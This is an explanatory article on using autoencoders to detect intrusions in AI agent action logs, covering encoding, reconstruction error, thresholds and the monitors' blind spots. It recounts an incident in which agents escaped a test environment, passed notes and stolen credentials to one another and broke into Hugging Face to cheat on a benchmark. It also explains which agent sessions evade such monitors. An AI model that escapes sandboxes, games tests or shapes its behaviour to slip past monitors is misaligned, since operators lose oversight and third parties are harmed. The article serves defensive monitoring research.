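# Autoencoder Anomaly Detection for Intrusions in AI Agent Action Logs

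## How does an autoencoder turn an agent's log into an alarm?

Autoencoder anomaly detection is a way to find unusual records without knowing in advance what they look like. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. A security team trains it on records of normal activity until it rebuilds such records with only small errors. The team then treats a large error on a new record as a possible sign of intrusion. Engineers tried the method on electric motors in the 1990s, and others have since applied it to network traffic and server logs. Researchers now use it on the action logs of AI agents.

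### Agents, logs and sessions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file readers, databases, shells or web browsers. For example, an agent asked to reconcile last month's invoices might open a folder, read forty files, query a database and write a spreadsheet. The action log records these calls in time order, with their arguments and responses, and sometimes the operating-system events they trigger. A session is one run of an agent on one task, and detectors usually score each session.

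How much a log holds depends on where the operator records it. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes logging messages between agents, tool requests and results, approvals, delegation, the use of credentials and changes to files, with at least an actor, an object and a time in each entry. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses much less, because operators often cannot access an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. Its detector needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, which a network gateway between the agent and its tools can capture.

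An agent can start behaving like an intruder in three ways. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent then works for that person instead of its user. Someone may also tamper with a tool so that its description or responses steer the agent away from its task. Or the agent may exceed its task without any attacker involved.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

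The last possibility occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been fixated on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve without cheating. In the technical report that OpenAI published later, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

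Much of the activity used valid credentials. OpenAI had issued the agents a shared login to an internal store of software packages, and from May onward they used it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any vulnerability. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them through the same channel. The agents also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, but checking whether each login was valid would still have missed a good part of the activity.

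On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a test run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Another alert came on July 5, after the package store had failed under the load. On July 19, almost a week after the worst of the intrusion, an alert for "unusual identity-related API call activity" led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had caught the intruder independently. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits an anomaly-detection pipeline in which language models sift security data for real signals. The company then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events recording the attacker's actions.

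### Why defenders model normal behaviour

Novelty detection learns from normal examples only and flags whatever does not resemble them. This suits agent logs because normal sessions accumulate every working day, while labelled attacks on agents are scarce. The Hugging Face intrusion had no earlier examples to learn from, since OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Several recent detectors nevertheless depend on labels. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, and that another system, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

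The idea predates its use with neural networks in security. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied it to system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They slid a short window along the calls of a normal run and recorded in a database which calls followed which, and at what distance. Each pair of calls in a new run that was missing from the database counted as a mismatch. In their small example, a run of eight calls that differs from the normal run in one place produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

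For the mail program sendmail, 112 specially composed messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so normal behaviour was compact. Real intrusions differed from it, though by small margins. With windows of 11 calls, one attack on sendmail had a mismatch rate of 5.2%, another ranged from 1.7% to 5.3% over four runs, and a third had only 0.3%. A mail-forwarding loop, which is a fault rather than an attack, reached 2.3%. Forrest and colleagues saw that a working system would need a threshold somewhere in this range. They also expected to miss an intruder who logs in to another user's account, which is close to what the agents did in 2026.

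In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising a program and by tracing it in live use. Anyone who monitors an agent also has to choose whether to collect normal behaviour from deliberate runs, live use or both.

A look-up table suited these programs because, as Forrest and colleagues pointed out, the code of most programs is static and makes its system calls at fixed places, which keeps the short-range order of calls steady. A language model has no such fixed path, so an agent given the same task twice may read the files in a different order, or search where it previously listed a directory. A table of exact matches would flag much of this as new. The defender instead needs to measure how far a session departs from the usual, taking into account quantities and text as well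 as the names of calls.

Autoencoders, which go back to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, offer such a measure. Within a decade, people were using them for novelty detection. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) built a classifier on the expectation that a network trained on one class would reconstruct instances of that class accurately and other instances poorly. Petsche, Darken and colleagues at Siemens trained a network to reconstruct the frequency spectra of signals measured from a healthy motor. In laboratory tests, the reconstruction error was small for healthy motors and larger for a motor with a fault.

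### From log to numbers

The first step is to divide the log into units. A short session can be a single unit. A long one can be split into overlapping windows of fixed length L, each starting r steps after the one before, a method that *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) describes for readings from a single sensor. A session of 100 tool calls with L = 20 and r = 10 gives nine windows. Each window gets its own error, and the designer must decide how to combine them. Suppose eight windows have an error of 0.5 and one has an error of 9. The average is about 1.4 and the maximum is 9, so a threshold of 2 flags the session only if the designer uses the maximum. Forrest and colleagues found that the abnormal part of most of their exploits was very short, which favours the maximum, but the maximum can also flag a long normal session because of one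 unusual window.

Next, each unit has to become a list of n numbers, a vector. Designers have several ways to do this and often combine them:

- Counts and other quantities: file reads, file writes, failed calls, bytes sent, minutes elapsed.
- Tool identities, by one-hot encoding. If an agent has five tools, each call becomes five numbers, all zero except for a one in the position of the tool called. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) encodes business-process logs in this way, with one block of positions for the activity and another for the person or system that performed it.
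- Text embeddings. A separate language model turns a piece of text into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning near one another. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) passes system logs through such a model and trains the autoencoder on the results.

The choice of conversion matters because any difference between sessions that is lost in the conversion cannot affect the error. For example, a detector that uses only counts cannot distinguish two sessions with equal counts, even if they touched different files.

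Then comes scaling. The usual method subtracts from each feature its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, a measure of its ordinary spread:

x = (raw value − μ) / σ

*Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), which describes a system for triaging network alerts, gives an example that shows why this step is needed. One feature has the value 232.5 against a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so it scales to 0.325. Another has the value 11,000 against a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, so it scales to 2.0. Before scaling, the deviations are 32.5 and 6,000. Because the error squares them, the second feature would contribute about 34,000 times as much as the first, and the error would depend almost entirely on that one feature. After scaling, the ratio is about 38. The values of μ and σ come from the training data alone, because an attack included in the calculation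 could inflate σ and make its own scaled deviation smaller.

### Compressing, rebuilding and comparing

The autoencoder proper has an encoder g and a decoder f. The encoder maps the scaled vector x, with its n numbers, to a shorter vector z with d numbers, and the decoder maps z back to a vector of the original length:

z = g(x), x̂ = f(z), with d < n

In the simplest case, the encoder is one layer, z = φ(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Larger networks stack several such layers. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, warns that the last layer of the decoder must be able to produce the values it has to match. Standardised features are often negative, and ReLU cannot output negative numbers, so a plain linear layer is a better choice for the last layer.

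The narrow middle layer, which holds z, is the bottleneck. Without it, or some other restriction, the network could learn to copy any input straight to its output, and the error would carry no information. The bottleneck must be narrow enough to prevent this copying but wide enough to preserve the input's important details. Michelucci compresses 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to 16 numbers and gets back digits that are nearly all legible. With 8 numbers, a 4 comes back as a 9. In intrusion detection, too narrow a bottleneck causes false alarms. *AegisUI* (2026), a detector for the interface messages that agents generate, narrows 18 features to 16 and then 8. An earlier version that narrowed them to 4 reconstructed even benign messages too poorly to be useful.

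The reconstruction error of a session is the mean squared difference between the vector that went in and the vector that came out:

E(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where j runs over the n features. Squaring makes one large discrepancy count for more than several small ones with the same total. Training adjusts the weights of g and f, in many small steps, to make the average of E over M normal sessions as small as possible:

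minimise (1/M) Σᵢ E(xᵢ)

This formula uses no attacks and no labels except the judgement that the M training sessions were normal. For features between 0 and 1, such as one-hot positions, designers sometimes train with binary cross-entropy, another measure of mismatch that is also smallest when the output equals the input.

After training, the operator sets a threshold τ and raises an alarm for any session with E(x) > τ. A common rule sets τ at a percentile of the errors on normal data. AegisUI uses the 95th percentile of its benign training errors, 0.0874, so about 5% of those training messages exceed the threshold. New benign messages will probably exceed it somewhat more often, since a network tends to do best on the examples it trained on. Setting the threshold on normal sessions held back from training avoids that bias. This rule lets the operator choose an approximate false alarm rate,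 but it doesn't take into account the errors that attacks produce, so the operator finds out only later how many attacks the threshold catches.

### Keeping the order of events

A vector of counts discards order. An agent that reads a customer file and then sends an email has the same counts as one that sends the email first, although only the first could have leaked the file in that message. A recurrent autoencoder keeps the order by processing a session one event at a time. Its encoder holds a running vector, the state, and updates it with each new event:

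hₜ = G(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the vector for event t. The state after the last event has a fixed length however long the session was, and it serves as the bottleneck. The decoder starts from that state and produces a rebuilt event for every step, so that the error can be computed step by step as well as for the whole session.

The two usual forms of G are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both contain gates, learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new event to let in. An LSTM has three gates and a memory cell separate from its state, while a GRU has only two gates and no separate cell, so it has fewer weights to train.

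*LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (2016) introduced the scheme for machinery, training an LSTM encoder and decoder only on normal sequences. The paper also gives a reason to reconstruct a sequence instead of predicting its next step. Some signals, such as the position of a hand-operated lever, are unpredictable even a moment ahead, so a predictor would be constantly wrong, even in normal operation. Reconstruction avoids this problem because the encoder processes the whole sequence before the decoder begins. An agent's actions are probably also hard to predict, since the next tool call depends on what a user asked for and what the last file contained. However, the detector can't score a window until it ends, and by then the agent may have done the damage.

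### A worked example: reads and writes

Suppose an agent edits documents, and we summarize each session's log with two numbers, file reads and file writes. In normal work the agent writes about as many files as it reads, so normal sessions lie near the line reads = writes, with a mean of (10, 10). The two counts have similar spread, so we can skip scaling.

With a bottleneck of one number, the best that a linear autoencoder can do is to record where along the line a session falls. The encoder subtracts the mean and averages the two deviations. The decoder adds that average back to both coordinates:

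z = ((reads − 10) + (writes − 10)) / 2, rebuilt session = (10 + z, 10 + z)

The alarm threshold is an error of 2. A session with 11 reads and 9 writes has deviations of +1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the decoder returns (10, 10). The error is (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1, which is below the threshold, so there is no alarm.

A session with 12 reads and 6 writes has deviations of +2 and −4. Their average is −1, so the decoder returns (9, 9). Each coordinate is off by 3, so the error is (3² + 3²) / 2 = 9 and the alarm goes off. The agent may have collected files it had no reason to edit, or a user may have asked it to check some documents and most needed no change.

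| Session (reads, writes) | Bottleneck z | Rebuilt as | Error | Alarm at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 9) | 0 | (10, 10) | 1 | no |
| (12, 6) | −1 | (9, 9) | 9 | yes |

The error in this example simplifies to (reads − writes)² / 4. The detector has therefore learned to raise an alarm when reads and writes differ by three or more, a rule that a person could have written by hand. With hundreds of features and several non-linear layers, nobody can write the rule down, which makes the method attractive but also harder to trust.

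### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector on sessions they already know to be attacked or normal. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked sessions that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. Unlike the true and false positive rates, it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a test has 10 attacked sessions and 1,000 normal ones, and the detector flags 8 of the attacked sessions and 50 of the normal ones. The true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, but precision is only 8 out of 58, or about 14%. If the test had 1,000 attacked sessions and the rates stayed the same, precision would be 800 out of 850, or about 94%. High precision on a test set that is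 half attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace where attacks are rare.

Many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two attacked sessions have errors of 9 and 1.5, and three normal ones have errors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The attacked session has the higher error in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC describes the ranking over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. At a threshold of 2, this detector catches only one of the two attacks.

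### The assumption underneath

An alarm may suggest that the session was unlike the training data and that something hostile caused it. The second inference is unsafe, so the alarm should be treated as a reason for someone to look at the session. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* observes that rare but legitimate traces also produce high errors, and Brömme declines to infer malicious intent from anomalous behaviour at all.

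An operator may also take a low error to mean that a session was ordinary, and for new kinds of attack this inference matters more than the one drawn from an alarm. It assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour badly, which training does not guarantee. The training objective lowers the error on normal sessions, but no term in it raises the error on anything else. High error on unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of the bottleneck. One number cannot carry two independent counts, so a session away from the line reads = writes loses information when it is compressed. How reliable this by-product is depends on the network and the attack. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that some inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data have zero reconstruction error.

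## When does an autoencoder reconstruct behaviour it has never seen?

Bouman and Heskes started with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises records by the few directions in which they vary most. The argument takes a few lines of algebra for PCA, and the simplest autoencoders compute the same thing. Bourlard and Kamp published much of this algebra in 1988. Bouman and Heskes applied it to anomaly detection and then looked for the same failure in larger networks.

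### The proof for linear detectors

Let V be a table with n rows and d columns, where each column is one of the d directions. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so VᵀV = I, the identity table, which leaves any vector unchanged. After subtracting the mean, PCA compresses and rebuilds a record x as follows:

z = Vᵀx, x̂ = Vz = VVᵀx

Now take any list c of d numbers and construct the record a = Vc. Its rebuilt version is

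â = VVᵀVc = Vc = a

so its error is zero. The records of this form make up the learned subspace, which is a line if d = 1 and a plane if d = 2. The numbers in c can be as large as we like.

The record a also has to be far from every training record, and not only from one of them. Let p = VVᵀx be the point in the subspace nearest to a training record x. The step from x to p is perpendicular to the subspace, so by Pythagoras

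|x − a|² = |x − p|² + |p − a|² ≥ |p − a|²

A finite training set occupies a limited region, but the subspace that the autoencoder reconstructs exactly extends beyond that region without limit. A record in this subspace can therefore be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have a reconstruction error of exactly zero.

A linear autoencoder omits the non-linear function φ. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, with the best possible weights, it finds the same subspace as PCA. Its encoder may stretch or rotate the compressed numbers by some table C, but its decoder reverses this, so the product VC⁻¹CVᵀ is still VVᵀ. Extra linear layers change nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single one. Offsets don't help either, since the best offsets only subtract the mean.

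### A session with 500 reads and 500 writes

In the reads-and-writes example, the learned subspace is the line reads = writes. Suppose the agent reads 500 files and writes 500, when it normally handles about 10 of each. Both deviations are +490, so z = 490 and the decoder returns (500, 500). The error is 0 and the session passes. A session with 12 reads and 6 writes has an error of 9 and raises an alarm. Even an ordinary session with 11 reads and 9 writes has a higher error than the session with 500 of each, because the error measures only a session's distance from the line, not its position along it.

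For agent logs, this predicts that a large change in volume can go unnoticed if it keeps the usual proportions, as some attacks would. Ransomware, for example, reads each file and writes back an encrypted copy. If someone induced the document agent to do this to a whole shared drive, reads and writes would rise together. Scaling the features doesn't help, because a rescaled line is still a line. Extra features help only if the attack disturbs their proportions. If the log also counts minutes elapsed, an attack that works through the files ten times faster than the agent normally does would leave the subspace, but one at the agent's normal pace would stay in it.

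A wider bottleneck adds more directions in which a record can move any distance without raising its reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder that compressed 18 features to 8, the dimensions that AegisUI uses, would have eight independent directions of this kind. However, unlimited movement requires features without an upper limit, such as counts and bytes. A one-hot position can only be 0 or 1, so a log encoded that way cannot contain an extreme value such as 500.

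### Past the edge of the data

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, and the proof for linear ones does not apply to them in general. Bouman and Heskes prove an exact result only for a very simple dataset, in which each normal record has two features with equal values. A network with ReLU units can reconstruct these records perfectly by using the linear solution plus an offset that keeps its units above zero. It then also reconstructs any record (c, c) where c is larger than any value in the normal records.

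Their intuition for other data is that, far enough beyond the last training records, the network becomes a linear function with an offset. A ReLU unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and past that point no more units switch between the two.

In practice, a ReLU network's predictions quickly become nearly linear outside its training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside that range. R² was always above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. They also proved that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and that the difference from that constant shrinks like 1/t at distance t. The proof covers two-layer networks in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, and neither the proof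 nor the experiments concern autoencoders.

Being linear is not enough to make the error small. Far out in a direction v, the record is x = tv and the rebuilt version is about tβ + k, where β is the network's slope and k is a fixed offset. The error is then

E = |t(β − v) + k|² / n

If β equals v, the error stays constant however large t becomes. Otherwise it eventually grows with t². Suppose the alarm threshold is 2 and the detector for reads and writes learns to return 99% of each deviation instead of all of it. At (500, 500), its reconstruction of each count is off by 4.9, which gives an error of 24 and raises an alarm. But the detector raises no alarm until the counts reach about (151, 151), fifteen times the normal volume. If it returns 99.9% of each deviation, the error at (500, 500) is only 0.24 and there is no alarm.

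Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn linear tasks correctly even far from the data, provided the training records extend in every direction. Returning the input unchanged is a linear task, but the theorem does not apply to a network with a bottleneck, because such a network cannot reproduce every direction. Its slopes may still be close to the right value along the directions in which normal sessions vary, because the bottleneck has to preserve those directions.

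Bouman and Heskes plotted cases in which an autoencoder accurately reconstructs points far from its training data. They drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional cloud and trained a small ReLU autoencoder with a one-dimensional bottleneck. Errors fell below 0.1 in a region well outside the cloud, lower than in much of the area occupied by normal data. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but errors were still low enough to concern Bouman and Heskes. When the training points were scattered around a curve, the regions of near-perfect reconstruction were larger, both in the small network and in a deeper one.

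### Units that level off

Sigmoid units are safer than ReLU units because they limit how large a value the network can reconstruct. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so if all the hidden layers use it, the weighted sums in the last layer have a fixed maximum. Suppose the largest file count such a network can produce is 30. Then the error of (500, 500) is at least 470², or 220,900, which is above any threshold in ordinary use. In the experiment with a single cloud, Bouman and Heskes found that the sigmoid network's region of low error ended at about the first and last training points. Most designers still use ReLU because deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

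The sigmoid network is protected because its units level off, and probably not because they are smooth. Bouman and Heskes group the activation functions by smoothness, with sharp-cornered ones such as ReLU affected most. But GELU, a popular function, is smooth everywhere and still keeps rising for large positive inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network far from its training data and found that it diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

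Recurrent autoencoders probably behave like the sigmoid networks. In their standard forms, the LSTM and the GRU pass only numbers between −1 and 1 to the output layer, although an LSTM's memory cell can hold larger ones, so a linear output layer can't produce unlimited values. But recurrent autoencoders can still miss an unusually high number of calls. If the detector reads windows of 20 calls, each starting ten calls after the last, then 500 reads and 500 writes in the usual alternation produce 99 windows that each look like ordinary work.

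Some evidence about unfamiliar inputs is more encouraging. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. Across eight datasets, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess possible without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the network's fixed offsets mostly determined the output. An autoencoder that behaved this way would reconstruct every unfamiliar session as something like the average normal session, and the large error would help a defender detect it.

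Kang and colleagues did not test autoencoders, though, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. Their inputs were also mostly rotated, noisy or redrawn images, and their theory covers only inputs with a length of at most 1, whereas Xu and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit. An agent that starts using strange commands may be closer to the images, while one that repeats its normal work fifty times is closer to the growing inputs.

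### Between two kinds of normal work

Many agents have more than one job, so their normal sessions form separate clusters with a gap between them. Bouman and Heskes found that an autoencoder may also reconstruct records in the gap. They trained a small ReLU network on two clouds of 100 points, and it accurately reconstructed points in an area between them, where there was no training data. They suspect that the units responsible had barely moved from their random starting values. A sigmoid network had a band of low error where the curves that fitted the two clouds crossed. Errors in the band were lower than those of many, but not all, normal points.

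An autoencoder may reconstruct records that fall between two clusters of training data because a small change in the bottleneck value z produces a small change in the decoder's output. If one job is stored as z = −1 and another as z = 1, moving z from −1 to 1 traces an unbroken path of outputs from the first cluster to the second, crossing the gap between them. A record on that path has zero error if the encoder maps it to the z that produced it. Training on the two clusters neither prevents nor guarantees this.

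Suppose an agent does two jobs. For billing, it looks up about 40 customers and sends no email. For newsletters, it sends about 40 emails and looks up no customers. If each session is recorded as (lookups, emails), a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of one number learns the line through (40, 0) and (0, 40). The session (20, 20) matches neither job, but it is on that line, so its reconstruction error is 0, even though the agent may have been emailing customer details to a stranger. The session (40, 40) is off the line, so the decoder returns (20, 20), the mean squared error is 400, and the detector raises an alarm.

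Suppose we add a third feature that counts shell commands, which neither job uses, and widen the bottleneck to two numbers so that it can also record how the size of each job varies. The learned subspace is then the whole plane where the shell command count is zero. Every combination of lookups and emails has zero error, including (40, 40) and (500, 500), and only a shell command can raise the error.

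Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, a direct follow-up to Bouman and Heskes. If a linear autoencoder can reconstruct several components of normal data, it must also reconstruct all their sums, because the outputs of a linear map always form a subspace. They call this join blindness. In a small test with two normal components, a linear network had an average error of 0.143 on new normal points and 0.136 on anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.456, slightly worse than chance. A ReLU network with the same bottleneck had an average error of 0.244 on new normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, with an AUROC of 1.000.

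So a non-linear network can separate two jobs, but the plots by Bouman and Heskes show that it sometimes doesn't. This suggests that if an agent has several jobs, a session mixing two permitted routines may score as normal. The operator can't tell from the training error whether it will.

### Blind spots in images of digits

Bouman and Heskes tested whether this happens beyond toy data using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder, a type designed for images, with a bottleneck of only two numbers so the whole bottleneck could be charted. They decoded each point on a grid of bottleneck values into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder again and recorded the reconstruction error.

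They first used the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data. At the point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area that the training digits occupied, they found an image that had features of all three but was not a recognisable digit. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed normal digit had an error of 8.47. Any threshold high enough to pass a single normal digit would pass this image too. With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, they found a blend of the two where the classes met, with an error of 0.022 against a minimum of 1.61. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these errors are presumably sums over the image and not averages.)

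A third region of low error, at the edge of the 1s, decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant. Few training examples looked like this, but most people would accept it as a 1. Some generalisation is useful, because a detector that reconstructed only what it had seen would raise an alarm at every new variation.

The gaps between 0.014 and 8.47, and between 0.022 and 1.61, make the problem look worse than it would be for a naturally occurring anomaly. The decoder generated the constructed images, so they contain only details it can reproduce. Real digits have details that two numbers cannot encode, which is why even the best-reconstructed real digit has a sizeable error. Bouman and Heskes also caution that many different images share the same two numbers, so a low error at a point on the grid does not mean every real image mapped there will have a low error.

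### Does the network copy its input?

A rival explanation for missed anomalies is that the network learns to copy any input to its output. You, Cui and colleagues (2022) call this the "identical shortcut" in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They trained three types of network to reconstruct features of images from 15 categories of industrial products and materials, and tested them on defects after every ten passes through the training data. The error on normal images kept shrinking, but the AUROC peaked and then fell steeply. A single layer x̂ = Wx + b shows how this could happen. If W is the identity matrix and b is zero, the layer reconstructs both the training data and any anomaly without error.

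The problem was worse when one network covered all 15 categories. When You et al. trained a separate network of the simplest type for each category, detection kept improving as the training error fell. This is another reason to be wary of using a single detector for an agent with many jobs.

*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) argues that a small enough bottleneck makes copying impossible. Suppose the layer before the bottleneck has D numbers and the bottleneck has d. To copy everything, the weight matrices on either side of the bottleneck must multiply to give the D × D identity. This means satisfying D² equations with only 2Dd adjustable weights, which Cai and colleagues conclude is impossible if d is less than D/2. Linear algebra gives a stronger result, because the product has rank at most d and so can't equal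 the identity for any d below D.

This rules out copying every input, but a detector can still miss anomalies by reconstructing some of them well. The detector for reads and writes has D = 2 and d = 1, so it cannot copy every session. It reconstructs (12, 6) incorrectly but reproduces (500, 500) exactly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks reconstructed some abnormal regions, and attribute this to generalisation. Bouman and Heskes chose a bottleneck of two numbers partly to exclude copying, but their constructed anomalies still went undetected.

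Copying does occur in other designs, especially where the input has a way around the bottleneck. *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) found that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, lead reconstruction networks to learn shortcuts. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, tested a large network with many connections from encoder to decoder on seven sets of medical images. Its mean AUROC rose from 0.590 to 0.805 when they added noise that limited how much information could reach the decoder. They also point out that the count of values in a bottleneck does not measure its capacity, because a single real number can in principle carry unlimited detail. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still describes the shortcut as a fundamental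 challenge for reconstruction methods.

Even where a narrow bottleneck prevents copying, someone has to choose its width, and the best width varies by dataset. On one set of chest X-rays, Cai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.605 with a bottleneck of 128 numbers, 0.729 with 4 and 0.665 with 1. On brain scans the best width was 32, with an AUROC of 0.871, and reducing it to 4 lowered the AUROC to 0.708. According to *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detection methods for medical images, researchers still find the best setting by looking at the test results, which a defender doesn't have for an attack that nobody has seen.

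### How many real anomalies slip through?

Bouman and Heskes show that blind spots exist, but they don't measure how often a real attack would fall in one. They found their anomalies by searching for them, and they used synthetic points and digits, not intrusion data.

Yamaç and colleagues made part of the missing measurement, again on digits. They rebuilt the Bouman and Heskes network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on real images of the other seven. The AUROC was 0.866, so an unfamiliar digit had a higher error than a normal one about 87% of the time. A network can evidently have severe blind spots and still rank most naturally occurring anomalies correctly.

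The results behind this average differ greatly between digits. Yamaç and colleagues reported results by digit for their own model, which has a wider bottleneck and a second stage. They chose a threshold on image error that flagged 2% to 5% of the images of each normal digit.

| Unfamiliar digit | Share flagged by image error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 0 | 95% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 1 | 12% |
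| 9 | 10% |

Yamaç and colleagues attribute the result for 1 to join blindness, since a 1 lies close to what the network can already build from 4s, 5s and 7s. A 9 also looks a lot like a 4 or a 7. If attacks on agents behave similarly, a detector could have a respectable average and still miss nine out of ten attacks of one type, those made up of steps the agent normally takes.

Performance also depends on which categories are normal, not only on how many. In the same study, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.910 with five normal digits, including 1. It had 0.829 with four normal digits (2, 3, 6 and 9) and 0.704 with seven, which left only 1, 3 and 7 as anomalies. The study by You and colleagues, which found that more categories made detection harder, used the same defects throughout. Here the anomalies changed along with the normal data, and whether 1 was an anomaly seems to have mattered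 more than the number of normal digits.

Blind spots also depend partly on chance. Bouman and Heskes found them in only some of the networks they trained, depending on the digits they chose and the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one epoch and came back after the next. Yamaç and colleagues flagged an average of 12% of the 1s, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between runs. An operator who retrains a detector every month may therefore get different blind spots each time, with no visible change in its error on normal sessions.

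Bouman and Heskes recommend that users at least search for these regions before relying on a detector. A grid search is enough when the bottleneck has two numbers. For larger bottlenecks they suggest projected gradient descent, which starts from a point and adjusts it in small steps to lower the error while keeping it within set limits. The same search could help an attacker who had a copy of the model. On agent logs it would also turn up records that no session could produce, such as one with minus three file reads, so someone would have to pick out the ones an agent could produce.

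## Does a high reconstruction error mean abnormal, or only hard to reconstruct?

An unfamiliar session can also have a low error if it is short and simple, because the network has little to reconstruct. Reconstruction error depends on both how unfamiliar and how complex an input is, so a high error alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

The detector for reads and writes can miss an attack and flag a legitimate session. Its error is (reads − writes)² / 4, and it raises an alarm above 2. A session with only two file operations has an error of at most (2 − 0)² / 4 = 1, so it cannot trigger an alarm, whichever files the agent touches. If a prompt injection makes the agent read a password file and copy it to a public folder, that is one read and one write, and the error is 0. A legitimate session with 40 reads and 36 writes has an error of 4 and triggers an alarm, even though its reads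 and writes differ by only about 5% of the total, compared with 10% in an ordinary session with 11 reads and 9 writes.

### House numbers that look more normal than the training data

The best-known evidence comes from generative models, which learn a probability distribution from their training data and can give any new input a likelihood. An unfamiliar input should have a low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with pairs of image collections, training on one and measuring the likelihood of the other. They expressed likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. These are the results for Glow, a model that computes likelihoods exactly:

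| Training images | Bits for new images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | Bits for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on. The same happened with two other types of model, including a variational autoencoder (VAE), which stores a probability distribution in its bottleneck instead of a single point. Models trained on photographs of faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

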